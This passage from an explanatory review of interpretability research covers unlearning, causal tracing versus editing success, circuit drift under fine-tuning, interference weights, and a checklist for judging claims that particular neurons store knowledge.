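Boglioni and colleagues built a larger test for unlearning, or training a model to lose particular information and keep the rest. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all of them. The models' general abilities stayed about the same.

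Boglioni and colleagues then tested three unlearning methods on removing the details of some groups while keeping those of others. They scored each method by how often its changes singled out a weight that held the unwanted details over one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. They also tested a simple method that was allowed to change only the correct weights, and it scored 0.915.

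Next, they fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and repeatedly asked about 100 people the models should have forgotten. The method with the correct list leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO leaked just as few phone and driver's licence numbers. The two methods also train the model differently, so their difference on email addresses may not be due to location alone.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They trained facts about invented authors into a random 10% of a model's neurons, then applied the same unlearning method either to those neurons or to a different 10%. Across four methods and two models, targeting the right neurons did not significantly improve the balance between forgetting and remembering. For one method on Llama-3.1-8B, the balance score was 0.619 with the right neurons and 0.625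 with the wrong ones. They also trained each set of neurons to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and the wrong neurons did this about as well as the right ones.

These results are compatible, because a change in one place can override information that remains in another. In the small network at (1.5, 1), either setting u1 to zero or lowering u2 from −1 to −3 changes the answer from A to B. But the second edit leaves neuron a's contribution intact, so the answer returns to A if later training raises u2 above −2. With u1 at zero, even raising u2 to zero doesn't bring back A. Lee and colleagues measured what the edited models could still produce, while the fine-tuning attack tested what further training could bring back.

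*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the neurons that look up a fact, not the later parts that extract it for the answer, because someone may find another way to extract the fact if it still enters the residual stream. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that tests of unlearning should examine the weights as well as the answers.

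The damage from unlearning also depends on how much the unwanted information overlaps with everything else in the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and three unlearning algorithms the same. Models in which different kinds of information were more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

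### Whether a location predicts where edits work

In the experiment described earlier, Hase and colleagues found almost no link between where causal tracing (garbling a subject and restoring activations) located a fact and where an edit succeeded. A link might be expected if causal tracing had found where the model stores the fact. But the editing method they used scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation to predict.

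They therefore repeated the test with four editing methods and five goals. Besides replacing a fact, they tried to erase it, to strengthen it, to bring back the answer the model gives when the subject is garbled, and to make the model answer correctly despite the garbling. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most for the last goal, which uses the same garbled input as tracing.

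Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Their other explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. On this view, the tracing result can be correct but useless for choosing a layer to edit.

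Tracing can be more reliable for facts on average than for a particular fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order. Tracing pointed to neurons in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Edits also worked best in roughly that region, but the layers did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

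Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer and compared the best layer for that fact with the best single layer for the whole collection. In most of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, the single layer succeeded more than 95% of the time. One of its worst results was for GPT-2 XL on a set of biographies, where it scored 0.83. The best layer for each fact scored 0.89 there, and the layer chosen by causal tracing scored 0.69. Since one layer suits most facts, a successful edit at that layer is weak evidence of where the model keeps any particular fact.

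The choice of edit can also make the wrong parts look special. Wang and Veitch first tried a simple edit that pushed each head's output along the average difference between its outputs on true and false answers. This worked much better at the 16 heads their probe had selected than at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), but the advantage largely disappeared with the optimised edits described earlier. The probe and the simple edit relied on the same activations, so the edit tended to work well at the heads the probe selected. A comparison with random parts is therefore fair only if the edit is as well adapted to them as to the selected parts.

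### Whether a location survives further training

A researcher who finds the weights behind an ability may want to train only those weights, hoping to improve the ability without damaging others. This assumes that the ability will still depend on the same weights after training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*.

They looked for each task's circuit, the set of weight matrices and connections that contribute most to it. As they fine-tuned all the weights, they repeatedly measured every connection's effect on the answers and added up the changes. The circuits changed considerably, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving neurons.

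Then they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. They updated either all the weights, only the 800 matrices in the original arithmetic circuit, or 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and neuron weights. Updating the circuit worked better than updating everything, but not noticeably better than updating the random matrices. The benefit seems to have come mainly from changing fewer weights.

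To test whether the circuit was out of date, the researchers used the circuit from an already fine-tuned model to choose which weights to update in the original model. This clearly improved results on both tasks. The method isn't practical, because it requires doing the training first, but the result supports their explanation. However, including more matrices in the original circuit also made it better than a random choice, so the original search may have missed some matrices that mattered from the start.

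Chen and colleagues argue that localised training seems to work in studies of unlearning because factual knowledge depends mostly on neurons, whose circuits move less. They compared removing biological knowledge with removing the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which relies mainly on attention. For biology, updating the original circuit gave a forgetting score of 0.736, while updating random matrices gave 0.716. For patterns, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The differences fit the argument, but both are small, and two tasks are not enough to separate knowledge from skills in general.

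A location is therefore valid only for the version of the model in which it was measured, and researchers have to measure it again after fine-tuning. They also have to check again that an ablated behaviour is still gone, since the harmful answers that B-TAP removed largely returned after training on 30 examples.

### When an effect is not evidence of a purpose

Even a weight with a confirmed effect on the output may not do anything useful. A residual stream has to carry far more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. Suppose a stream of two numbers represents three tokens as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If an output score uses the first number to detect the first token, the score also rises by 0.7 when the third token appears, whether or not that helps.

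In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such side effects in a one-layer transformer. It had 2.9 million weights and used a stream of 256 numbers for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied its matrices together to get "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another part of the model or on an output score. They counted a virtual weight as interference if it was irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

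In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "IN" should be followed by "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output score favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this effect.

They then measured two properties of virtual weights:

- effectiveness, an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight
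- helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed the weight

A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was effective or helpful. Effectiveness was a better guide to helpfulness. The most effective weights were helpful, but below that level helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. For example, in one feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, some of the weights with large effects on the output were harmful. An ablation can therefore show that a weight affects the output without showing that it improves anything.

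Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But tens of millions of helpful ones remained, more weights than the original model has, so removing interference did not make the model simple enough to read.

It is unclear how common harmful weights are in larger models. The model tested here was tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the interference. Also, a virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so deleting one doesn't correspond to any edit of the model's actual weights. The distinction between a weight's effect and its benefit still applies to ordinary ablations. Since a weight can help on some tokens and hurt on others, finding out what it is for requires measuring the loss over a large and varied collection of text.

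### How to judge a published claim

Suppose a paper claims that 500 neurons store a model's knowledge of chemistry, and the evidence is that removing them lowers the model's chemistry scores. A reader can check this claim with the steps below, in order. The early steps require only the paper, but the last requires access to the model. If the claim fails a step, a weaker version may still hold, such as "removing these neurons lowers chemistry scores more than removing random ones does".

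1. Work out whether "store" means that the model needs the neurons, or only that editing them can change an answer.
2. Look at the measure and the replacement value. Be wary if accuracy started near 0% or 100%, or if zero was the only replacement.
3. Check that the effect comes from questions that played no part in choosing the neurons.
4. Find the effect of removing matched random neurons, and of removing neurons selected for a similar subject, such as physics.
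5. Find out how well the search method recovers information from known weights. If it typically finds half of them, the paper can't claim that chemistry depends on these 500 neurons alone.
6. If the evidence is a successful edit, look for an equally thorough search for edits elsewhere.
7. If the paper claims to have erased the knowledge, look for tests with reworded questions and further fine-tuning. If the neurons come from an earlier version of the model, look for a new measurement on the current one.
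8. If the paper says what the neurons are for, check whether removing them makes predictions worse on ordinary text about chemistry, and not merely different.
9. If the model and code are public, first run an edit that should change nothing, then repeat the main ablation on a few dozen new questions. Include a second set of random neurons, chosen without looking at the paper's results.
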